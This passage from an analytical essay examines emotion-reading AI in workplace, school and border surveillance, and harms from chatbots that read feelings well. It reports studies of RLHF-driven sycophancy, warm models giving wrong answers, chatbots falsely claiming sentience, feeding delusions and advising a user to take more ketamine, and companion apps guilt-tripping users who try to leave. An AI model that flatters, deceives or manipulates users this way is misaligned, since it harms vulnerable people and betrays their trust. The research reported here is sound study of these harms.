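The main argument for using these systems despite their errors is that many people have no one better to turn to. Stamatis and colleagues cite estimates that only 6.9% of people with mental disorders worldwide receive effective treatment, and that 137 million Americans live in areas with too few mental-health professionals. The median wait for a psychiatric appointment in the United States is 43 to 67 days. A chatbot is available immediately at any hour and costs little.

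In a national survey by Sentio, nearly half of the respondents who had a mental-health diagnosis and used language models said they used the models for support. Stamatis and colleagues cite what seems to be the same survey but overstate the result by describing the respondents as people with mental-health conditions in general. The survey is evidence that people want this support, but it doesn't show that the support helps them. Stamatis and colleagues also cite a review of earlier studies in which conversational AI reduced symptoms of depression and distress. This average reduction is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what happens to the rare user in crisis.

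Another argument is that people tell a machine what they hide from other people, perhaps because it won't be shocked or tell anyone. OpenAI's figures show that very many people write to ChatGPT about suicide, but not whether they have also told a person. In OpenAI's account of his chats, Adam Raine said he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and they had ignored him. But *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* warns that patients may not answer an AI system's direct questions about suicide truthfully, and proposes also inferring risk from their medical history. Researchers could test the argument by having a chatbot and a clinician ask the same people the same questions, in random order, and comparing the answers.

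The value of a flawed chatbot depends on what the student would have done without it. If he would have told nobody, a chatbot that misses his hint leaves him no worse off, unless its reply adds to his distress. If he would have rung his sister, he could lose his best chance of help. Figures on access to therapy aren't enough to tell which case applies, because someone without a therapist may still have a sister or a crisis line to call.

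Privacy also makes the handover harder. If users learn that a message can lead to a police visit, those who confided because the chat felt private may stop, so a system that contacts outsiders more readily could detect fewer people in distress. A company can reduce this conflict by setting a low threshold for offering a crisis line and asking the student directly whether he is safe, and a much higher one for contacting anyone without his consent.

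## What happens when employers, schools and states act on inferred emotion?

A chatbot that offers someone a crisis line responds directly to the person whose message it has read, but software used by employers, schools and border agencies usually reports the emotion it infers to a manager, head teacher or officer. That official may act on the inference without telling the person that it exists.

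### From a message to a decision

Suppose an insurance company uses a language model to infer emotion from its staff's internal chat. After a meeting, a claims handler writes to a colleague, "Great, a third reorganisation. I'll start packing my desk." She is joking, but the company could still deny her a promotion because of the message.

| Step | What happens | What she can see or contest |
|---|---|---|
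| Collection | The software copies the message from the chat system | A monitoring clause in her contract, if there is one |
| Scoring | A model rates the message strongly negative | Nothing |
| Dashboard | The software combines it with her other messages and draws a falling line called "engagement" | Nothing, unless the company shows staff their own scores |
| Interpretation | Her manager concludes that she wants to leave | His conclusion, if he asks her about it |
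| Decision | He recommends someone else for promotion | The outcome, but perhaps not the reason |

Her manager may never read the joke, because the dashboard shows him only the line. Even if she found out about the score, she would have trouble contesting it. An employee accused of arriving late can point to the door log, but one accused of being disaffected has little to offer except her own word, and a company that buys this software has usually decided not to rely on what staff say about themselves. Her best evidence is the original message, which she loses if the company keeps the scores and deletes the messages.

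Real workers describe a similar position. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, interviewed 15 workers in the United States. Nine didn't know whether their employer used software to infer their emotions. The six who knew about such software said they couldn't see what information it produced or how their employers used it. A working paper from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, raises the same problem for algorithmic management in general, according to People Matters' *AI surveillance at work raising new mental health risks, warns ILO study*. The working paper proposes that workers have a right to an explanation and to human review. Human review would help the claims handler only if the reviewer read her messages and not just the chart.

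### Call centres, chat logs and job interviews

One customer service representative told Roemmich and colleagues that when the software monitoring her calls judged that she wasn't "perky enough", it sent her a private prompt: "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!"

The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* summarises a magazine feature by the journalist Ellen Cushing that describes similar tools at other companies. The insurer MetLife monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents' voices, not text. Burger King is piloting a headset chatbot called Patty that rates how friendly employees are. Patty is a chatbot, so it may well use a language model, but The Decoder doesn't say whether it does, or whether it judges friendliness from words or from tone.

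Companies can also buy sentiment analysis of their staff's written messages. The Decoder names Aware, which connects to the workplace chat service Slack, and Microsoft's Azure. This shows that the products exist, but not that anyone has lost a job or a promotion because of them. "Sentiment analysis" could mean anything from a word list to a large language model. Companies don't have to report using software that looks for signs of distress, as The New Indian Express points out, so nobody has good figures on how common it is. A manager could paste a call transcript into an ordinary chatbot and ask whether the agent sounded resentful, and no survey of emotion-reading products would count that use.

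In hiring, the best-known dispute concerns HireVue, which sells candidate-screening software. The American Civil Liberties Union alleges that HireVue and its client Intuit denied a promotion to a deaf employee, and that the rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims. The Decoder doesn't say that the software scored her emotions, so the case is at most indirect evidence about emotion inference. But emotion scores would share a problem with the email's advice. A candidate told to listen more actively has nothing specific to dispute, and can't tell whether the software misjudged her answers or her way of communicating.

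None of these cases firmly establishes that a language model inferred a worker's emotion from text. They are still useful evidence about what happens after a manager receives a score, because that depends less on the type of software.

### What workers expect

Nazanin Andalibi's research group at the University of Michigan has done much of the research on how workers see these tools. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues surveyed 395 adults in the United States for *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*. Participants rated 28 hypothetical uses of emotion inference by an employer, half based on facial expressions and half on what employees say or write and how they say it. They then described the benefits and risks in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers by theme.

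| What participants wrote | Share |
|---|---:|
| Employers would believe wrong readings | 36% |
| Employers would make unjust decisions, such as firing people | 33.4% |
| They saw no benefit to themselves | 32% |
| It might detect a health condition early | 15.9% |
| They would change how they behave to satisfy the software | 7.6% |
| They would refuse it, for example by quitting | 3.5% |
| It might reduce bias | 3% |

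About a third of participants saw no benefit, even though all the imaginary uses had a helpful purpose, such as preventing harm. The small percentages are harder to interpret because they count people who thought of an answer unprompted, and many more might have agreed with it if the researchers had suggested it. Corvite and colleagues added 106 people from marginalised groups to a broadly representative sample of 289, so the combined percentages aren't estimates for the whole country. Most participants were imagining the software, not describing their own experience of it.

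A later survey of nearly 600 people found low comfort with emotion AI in all 11 settings it covered, including work, job interviews, schools, border control and even healthcare, which was rated highest. University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025) emphasises that marginalised groups are less comfortable than others, but it also reports that people of colour were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as job interviews and public spaces. People with disabilities and people of colour may have quite different concerns, which an employer could miss by consulting "marginalised staff" as one group.

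Roemmich and Andalibi's *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* found that participants judged workplace uses of emotion inference more favourably when the aim was safety or mental-health support for a whole group than when it was medical diagnosis. The scenarios assumed confidentiality and consent, which may be absent in a real workplace.

Group reports may reveal an individual's score even if the employer means to keep it confidential. Suppose a dashboard shows only the average score of a five-person team, on a scale from −1 (unhappy) to 1 (happy). The average is usually 0.20, but it rises to 0.35 in a week when one member is on holiday. If the other four people's scores haven't changed, the manager can work out that the absent member's usual score is 5 × 0.20 − 4 × 0.35 = −0.40. In a team of fifty, ordinary changes in other people's scores would probably hide the absent member's.

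### Do workplaces get the promised benefits?

Supporters argue that emotion-reading software could catch burnout early. In Brodsky's *The workplace learns to feel*, an article published by IBM, the computer scientist Aniket Bera describes a tool that could detect emotional exhaustion across several teams and alert a manager before it spreads. He thinks this would be especially useful for remote teams, whose members may not realise they are losing touch. His examples rely on slumped posture and drifting eye contact, so they concern video more than text.

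Nick Haber's group at Stanford University puts AI agents into Slack conversations to point out when colleagues have ignored someone's message. This seems less intrusive than scoring moods, because the colleagues can check the agent's claim by scrolling up.

The article offers little evidence that emotion monitoring reduces burnout. Magy Seif El-Nasr, another researcher it quotes, has found links between how teams regulate their emotions and how well they perform. But performing well may make it easier for a team to stay positive, and even if good regulation does improve performance, a manager's dashboard may not improve regulation. Roemmich and colleagues say that claims of better organisational outcomes aren't scientifically well established, but they later call the potential benefits to organisations "well-established", citing the same two industry sources both times.

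An employer could test whether the software reduces burnout by randomly assigning some teams to use it and others to take an ordinary anonymous survey, then comparing sick leave, resignations and self-reported exhaustion. The survey is the right comparison because it costs little and lets people choose what to disclose. If understaffing is causing the burnout, the employer could also learn this from overtime records, and would need more staff whether or not it used the software.

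The other main argument is that software assesses everyone by the same standard, whereas managers have favourites and bad days. A few of Corvite and colleagues' participants hoped for this, including a transgender East Asian woman looking for work who thought it might avoid employers' biases. But a rule applied to everyone can still be consistently wrong about some groups, as the studies of dialect and personas suggest. The Decoder cites a study by Lauren Rhue in which face-reading software judged Black basketball players to be angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling. To support the claim of fairer hiring, a vendor would have to show that its scores predict job performance, and do so about equally well for different groups, not just that the same person gets the same score twice.

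### School software that looks for distress and threats

Thousands of American school districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might harm themselves or someone else. The programs alert school staff and sometimes the police. Lurye (2025) says in the Associated Press report *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that the programs use artificial intelligence, but does not say whether that includes a language model. Most of the documented cases concern text, though Gaggle also scans images.

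The best figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Homework triggered more than 200 of the false alarms. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

So slightly more than a third of the alerts concerned something officials thought worth attention. That is better than the 12% in the earlier example of a crisis detector, but "worth attention" is a much looser standard than "at risk of suicide". The figures also don't show how many pupils in danger the software missed. Lurye notes that companies keep their false-alarm rates private, so the public can learn them only where a school keeps its own records.

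False alarms may also depend on what a school asks its pupils to write. Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, in one year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four. A pupil there had to see the principal after writing a short story with a mildly violent scene. Creative writing probably explains part of the difference, although pupils at the arts school might also write more openly about real distress.

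An alert from school monitoring software can lead to a student's arrest. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software was monitoring the chat, and school officers arrested her the same morning. Her parents allege in a lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and that she couldn't speak to her parents until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, a psychological assessment and 20 days at an alternative school.

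The pupil's mother blames technology that picks out words without context, and a better model might have recognised the message as an offensive joke. But school officials, officers and a court also handled the case, and any of them could have read the rest of the chat. Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which left little room for judgement. Human review doesn't protect pupils much if the rules require the reviewer to pass on every alert.

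In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation under a state law on mental-health emergencies, or about one case for every seven alerts. Supporters could see these cases as urgent help, while critics could point to Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, who says many children remember the experience as traumatic. The number of cases alone can't settle the disagreement, because it doesn't show whether the children were in danger or got better afterwards.

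School officials in Lawrence say the technology has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A counsellor in Vancouver also values the less serious alerts, because they give her a reason to meet pupils she doesn't know. These reports matter, since preventing one suicide could outweigh a great many awkward conversations. But the officials who credit the software also chose it, and nobody knows how many of these pupils would have told a friend or a teacher anyway. Districts could find out more by introducing the software in some schools a year before others and comparing suicide attempts and violent incidents. Several districts would need to pool their results, because such events are too rare in a single district to show a difference.

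### Contesting the software in Lawrence

Pupils who object to the monitoring can't easily opt out, since they need school accounts to do their work. In Lawrence, journalism students persuaded the district to exempt their files. In August 2025, nine current and former students sued, accusing the district of "drag-net searches and seizures" of protected expression, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. The district denies violating their rights.

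The students have had trouble even getting information. Gaggle's software reportedly blocked an emailed request for records, according to the AI Incident Database, which also notes that Gaggle denies compromising privacy. The Student Press Law Center's *Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district* (2025) reports that the students accused school officials of censoring student journalists after the lawsuit.

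The district then stopped using Gaggle and asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly for that reason. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district didn't tell the court it had begun using a similar product, ManagedMethods. The school board hadn't voted on the replacement. According to Signegy's blog post *Kansas School Swapped AI Surveillance Tools to Escape a Lawsuit* (2026), a federal judge ruled in April 2026 that the switch didn't make the case moot. If changing vendors could end such a case, students would have to sue again after each change.

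### Emotion charts at the border

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has bought Onyx, a software tool from Fivecast. Documents that 404 Media obtained through freedom of information requests show that Onyx charts emotions such as anger and disgust in social media posts, and a later 404 Media report adds that it can follow them over time. CBP says it uses such technology to analyse public information about travellers who it believes may threaten public safety, national security, or lawful trade and travel, according to Slashdot's *DHS Has Spent Millions On an AI Surveillance Tool*. CBP also reportedly uses Babel X, a tool that includes sentiment analysis, to monitor travellers, refugees and asylum seekers (Tech Newsday, *Customs and Border Protection (CBP) utilizes AI-powered tool to monitor travelers*, 2023).

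Fivecast says Onyx analyses text, images and video with "advanced AI and machine learning", which could mean a language model or a much simpler classifier. The CBP documents date from 2023 or earlier, so the current software may work differently. The purchase doesn't show that an officer has ever refused someone entry because of an emotion chart.

If an airport officer acted on inferred emotion, the traveller would have less chance of contesting it than an employee or a pupil. Suppose a man posts angrily for a month after an air strike kills his cousin, and an officer who has seen a chart of the emotions inferred from his posts later questions him for three hours. Nobody has to show the man the chart, and he may think the officer chose him at random. Even an accurate reading would be poor evidence of danger, because very many people are angry online and almost none of them are planning an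 attack.

The supporters' case comes largely from the industry. Kristin Wood, a former CIA official who advises Fivecast's clients, writes on a company page that tools such as Onyx are making a difference against fentanyl trafficking, and points to the arrest of cartel leaders in July 2024. Onyx also maps people's networks and recognises objects in images, so an arrest can't show that its emotion charts helped. A fair test would measure whether officers who see the charts identify real threats more accurately than officers who see only the posts.

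### What better accuracy would leave unsolved

More accurate readings would reduce some of these harms. Many pupils in Lawrence would not have been called to the office if the model could distinguish homework from a confession, and the district says it adjusted Gaggle's settings to reduce false alerts. Better recognition of jokes would help the claims handler. Reducing errors that fall mainly on certain groups would address much of the complaint about discrimination.

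Other objections would remain even if every reading were correct. One teacher told Roemmich and colleagues that software might show she was really happy at work, and that she didn't think anybody needed to know that either. A social worker in the same study accepted staff surveys, because she could choose whether to answer, but objected to software that inferred her feelings from how she wrote. Both objected to losing the choice of what to disclose, and a more accurate system takes away more of that choice. Accuracy can also make a leak worse. Value the Markets' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance* reports that journalists from The Seattle Times and the Associated Press accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive student documents through a records request to the Vancouver schools. The documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

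Organisations can also reuse a reading for a new purpose. The New Indian Express warns that inferences from wellbeing apps could influence insurance or judgements of someone's suitability for a role. For example, an employee might agree to a stress check to get counselling, and her employer might then use the result to choose whom to lay off. She hasn't agreed to that use, and testing the app for counselling wouldn't establish that it was good enough for layoffs, where a false alarm could lose someone their job. In the Tennessee case, which is similar, Gaggle's software supplied the message that led to an arrest. The company's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said that the school hadn't used the product as intended, which was to find early warning signs before a problem reached the police. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has reported that personal information from social media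 has helped US authorities target dissent and subject religious and ethnic minorities to extra vetting.

Monitoring can also make people pretend to be cheerful. One participant in Corvite and colleagues' study said she would fake a smile to hide her mental state from her employer. Another, who is disabled, expected to spend a "massive amount of energy" on masking, which means imitating the behaviour that other people expect, even when alone in the office. The researchers call this effort emotional labour. It may leave people more tired and distracted, which would defeat the purpose of a wellbeing programme. It also makes the data unreliable, because the software records emotions that people are faking.

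Service jobs have always required a pleasant manner, and supervisors listened to calls long before this software existed. But a supervisor who listens to a few calls a week leaves an agent some time to be flat or tired, while software can score every call. Roemmich and colleagues also found that workers put on a cheerful manner partly to keep their real feelings private. Software that detected those feelings would remove that protection, so greater accuracy would make the problem worse for these workers. An employer that mainly wants to know whether customers find an agent pleasant can ask the customers.

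## Can a model harm the person whose feelings it reads well?

People who confide in a chatbot usually want it to understand their feelings, unlike workers who hide theirs from an employer. But a model can harm these people too, even when it reads their feelings accurately, because identifying a feeling correctly doesn't ensure that the model responds well.

Suppose a man writes to a chatbot: "Remortgaged the flat for the café. My wife's barely speaking to me, but I know this is the one." The model correctly infers that he is hopeful, hurt and a little frightened. If its developers trained it to help him, it might acknowledge the strain and ask how long he could pay the mortgage if the café had no customers. If they trained it to please him, it might say that his wife can't see his vision. A lender's chatbot could offer him another loan while he feels most committed, and a companion app that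 profits from long conversations might tell him that nobody else believes in him. All four replies are based on the same reading of his feelings, so they would score the same on a test of emotion recognition.

### Why training on approval rewards validation

A chatbot can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a reward model to predict which reply people prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, attribute sycophancy to this process, because users often approve of replies they agree with and engage more with agreeable chatbots. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language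 models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, suggest that raters may also unintentionally reward warmth over correctness. They cite a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew over concerns about sycophancy.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In the usual version, the reward model gives replies A and B scores r_A and r_B, and the probability that people prefer A is

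1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If raters choose a validating reply, A, over another reply, B, 55% of the time, A's score (r_A) is higher than B's (r_B) by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Developers then train the chatbot to maximise the score of its replies minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model. In the ideal solution, this multiplies the odds of giving A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to give the two replies equally often now gives the validating one 88% of the time. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution exactly, and developers also reward other things, such as accuracy, but a slight preference among raters can still turn the chatbot into a flatterer.

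A model can agree with a stated opinion without reading emotions, but reading them helps it work out what someone wants to hear when they haven't said so. The man with the café never asks for reassurance, but a model that recognises his fear can tell that reassurance would please him.

### Warmer models made more mistakes

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether making a model warmer makes it less reliable. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations: GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

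The original and warm models answered 500 trivia questions, 500 questions that invite common misconceptions, 500 medical exam questions and 125 questions about conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on the misconceptions, 5.4 on the conspiracy theories and 4.9 on the trivia.

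The researchers also added to each question a sentence in which the user expressed an emotion, described their relationship to the model or said how much was at stake. In another version, the user said they believed a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
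| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from separate statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. The 7.4-point average is a better summary than the abstract's increase of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of language model and question.

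Sadness widened the gap in reliability between the warm and original models by 60%, while anger and happiness didn't significantly change it. The warm models were therefore least reliable, compared with the originals, for the people who most needed care. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2026 summary of the study gives an example of a wrong answer. Most models confirm that coughing to prevent a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer model might call it "an interesting response".

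The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the 7.4-point gap in error rates to 7.0. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' extra errors. However, the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth.

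Instructing a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects, but it still reduced Qwen-32b's accuracy by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. A company that builds a companion on someone else's model could therefore cause this loss of accuracy with a few lines of instructions. The results are also consistent with the experiments in which steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards "loving" made it more sycophantic.

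All five models date from 2024, and large companies use more elaborate training than the study did. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare. Few people mention feeling low before asking a trivia question, but a frightened patient might well mention their fear before asking about a symptom.

Models may not have to become less accurate to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, also ask whether empathy itself or the training data causes the problem. They rewrite the users' messages in the training conversations to be disagreeable and pair them with warm, calming replies, so that the examples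 show warmth without agreement. They report that ordinary warmth training also makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find this effect on a standard set of harmful requests, so it may depend on the type of attack or on the training data.

### Chat logs from people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined what chatbots had written to 19 people who reported psychological harm from using them. Relatives provided some of the logs, and many participants belonged to a support group. One participant had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

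The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Ifländer and colleagues mistakenly describe them as over 391,000 conversations, which overstates the number about 80-fold. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was 82, so a few very long conversations supplied much of the data.

The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to check every message for 28 features, such as claims of sentience or declarations of love. In a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. The model flagged 37.5% of chatbot messages as attributing grand significance to users or their ideas. One chatbot told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

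When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The chatbot may have read the user's affection correctly each time, but it did harm by returning that affection and supporting it with the falsehood that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This could mean that romance keeps people talking, or that people who are already deeply involved are more likely to send romantic messages.

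These logs can't show how common such harm is. The participants volunteered because they had been harmed, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. The logs also can't show which features of the conversations were dangerous, because there are none from people who talked to chatbots just as much and were not harmed.

The figure for sycophancy especially needs such a comparison. Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one passage and more than 80% in another. But their definition includes summarising what the user has said, which chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages and which good counsellors also do. They also give inconsistent figures for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts, with 33% of cases in one passage and 17% in another.

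About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. GPT-5 also showed sycophancy, but the researchers had too little data to compare the two models. The logs are most useful as a record of what can happen over thousands of messages.

### Belief spirals in a rational user

Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

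It would be natural to blame careless reasoning for cases like this. Chandra and colleagues therefore built a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly from what she is told. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe, which in the model they are, and starts out undecided. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view. If she currently thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with a probability of 70%.
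2. The bot receives two pieces of evidence. Each points to the truth with a probability of 3/5 and to the falsehood with a probability of 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. An impartial reply reports one at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever will most strengthen the view she has just stated, even if the bot has to invent it.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

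The bot's degree of sycophancy, π, is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. At first the user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each report of danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. If she hears 12 more reports of danger than of safety, her odds rise to 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure of a falsehood. The researchers call this a catastrophic spiral if it happens within 100 rounds.

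One study simulated 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial bot. They became significantly more common even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half of the simulated users spiralled when every reply was sycophantic. A bot that invented evidence at random caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one, so false information was only part of the cause. The rest came from a loop in which the bot strengthens a view and the user then states it more often.

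Forcing the bot to tell the truth reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When the user states the false view, a truthful sycophant can support it with a real fact 64% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the two pieces of evidence points the wrong way (1 − 0.6²). An impartial bot would report such a fact only 40% of the time.

Warning the user that the bot might be sycophantic also helped. In this version, she estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but were still more common than with an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, she noticed the flattery and stopped trusting the bot. For a warned user, a truthful sycophant was more dangerous than a lying one, probably because selective truths are harder to detect.

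The remaining risk for a warned user is small. A rational person who starts undecided and understands how the evidence reaches her will become 99% sure of a falsehood at most about once in 99 times, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. This limit follows from probability theory and doesn't depend on the simulation. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase in risk matters when so many people use chatbots.

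In this simplified model, the user gets all her evidence from the bot, whereas a real person could ask a doctor or a spouse. Real people also misjudge evidence and sometimes want to believe things, which could make them more vulnerable than the model's user. The researchers chose the probabilities arbitrarily, but they report that the pattern doesn't depend strongly on them.

The model also contains no emotions, so it shows that a bot can draw someone into a false belief without reading feelings. Emotion reading might make a spiral more likely if it helped a bot detect a suspicion the user hadn't stated. An emotional bond could too, if it led the user to stop talking to the people who would contradict the bot.

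### Does emotion reading explain AI persuasion?

Unlike a sycophantic model, which strengthens what a person already thinks, a persuasive model moves them towards a position that someone else has chosen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again.

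| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The evidence suggests that the models won mainly because of how much information they supplied, rather than by sensing what each person felt. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to similar lengths and speeds, the models lost their advantage over the coached debaters.

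This constraint cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. People's ratings of the argument's strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of feeling understood fell by only 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

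Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or reflective listening did no better than those who relied on facts. This is also evidence against emotion reading as the explanation, although these were text conversations between strangers.

None of this rules out a role for emotion. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by giving information, and didn't vary how well the models read people's feelings. People also felt less understood under the constraint, though this drop was smaller. A more direct test would give the same model a correct summary of each person's emotions, someone else's summary, or no summary, and hold the number of claims constant. If the correct summary made the model more persuasive, reading emotions would be part of the cause.

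In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. People rated the model higher than the canvassers on arousing emotion, but also on every other method of persuasion the researchers asked about. The largest difference was in helping people make a concrete plan to give. The ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

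When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A single conversation therefore seems to do limited lasting damage. But a companion chatbot may have hundreds of conversations with the same person, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether the effects accumulate.

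### Attachment and dependence

Attachment to a chatbot can harm someone even if their opinions never change. A person may come to need the chatbot, feel distressed without it or see less of other people. The main randomised evidence comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

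The people with personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who chose their own topics, by 0.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, but slightly lonelier, by 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4. The engaging voice, which the researchers had made more emotionally responsive, led to less dependence than text, by 0.11, though this is evidence about voice as well as words. All the differences are very small, but they count against the simple view that the more a chatbot engages with someone's feelings, the more dependent that person becomes.

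People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where they started on these measures. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these differences. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and turned to ChatGPT more because of the breakup.

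Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole group. Because everyone in the study used a chatbot, the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change. They mention holidays and the seasons as other possible causes. Participants used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user for 28, so the results may not apply to someone who talks to a companion chatbot for hours every night.

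A company can also exploit an attachment on purpose. Moore and colleagues cite a 2025 study by De Freitas and colleagues, *Emotional manipulation by AI companions*, which found that companion apps use manipulative tactics when users try to end a conversation. For example, an app might try to make a user feel guilty by writing, "You're leaving already? I'll be here on my own." The app doesn't have to read emotions well to do this, because a goodbye is easy to recognise and the same line can work on many people. Reading emotions better could make such an appeal more effective by showing who feels guilty easily, but it could also help a well-designed companion recognise who needs encouragement to log off.

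To measure the harm, researchers could randomly assign users of one app to a version that makes guilt appeals when they try to leave or a version that only says goodnight. Besides how long people stay, they should record sleep, contact with friends and whether people wish they had left sooner, to see whether the extra time harmed them.

### Why rated empathy is not an outcome

There is a serious case for emotionally responsive chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Hatch and colleagues in which online raters struggled to tell chatbots' replies from therapists' and rated the chatbots' as more empathetic and culturally competent. They also cite a study by Gabriel and colleagues in which clinical psychologists judged language models' replies to people seeking support on Reddit to be as empathetic as those from other users.

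But an empathy rating measures only how a reply comes across. The online raters in Hatch and colleagues' study weren't the people in distress, so their ratings couldn't show whether anyone's depression improved or anyone followed bad advice. Even a patient's own rating, given just after the conversation, mostly shows whether the reply felt good at the time. The man with the café might rate "she can't see your vision" very highly and later lose his flat.

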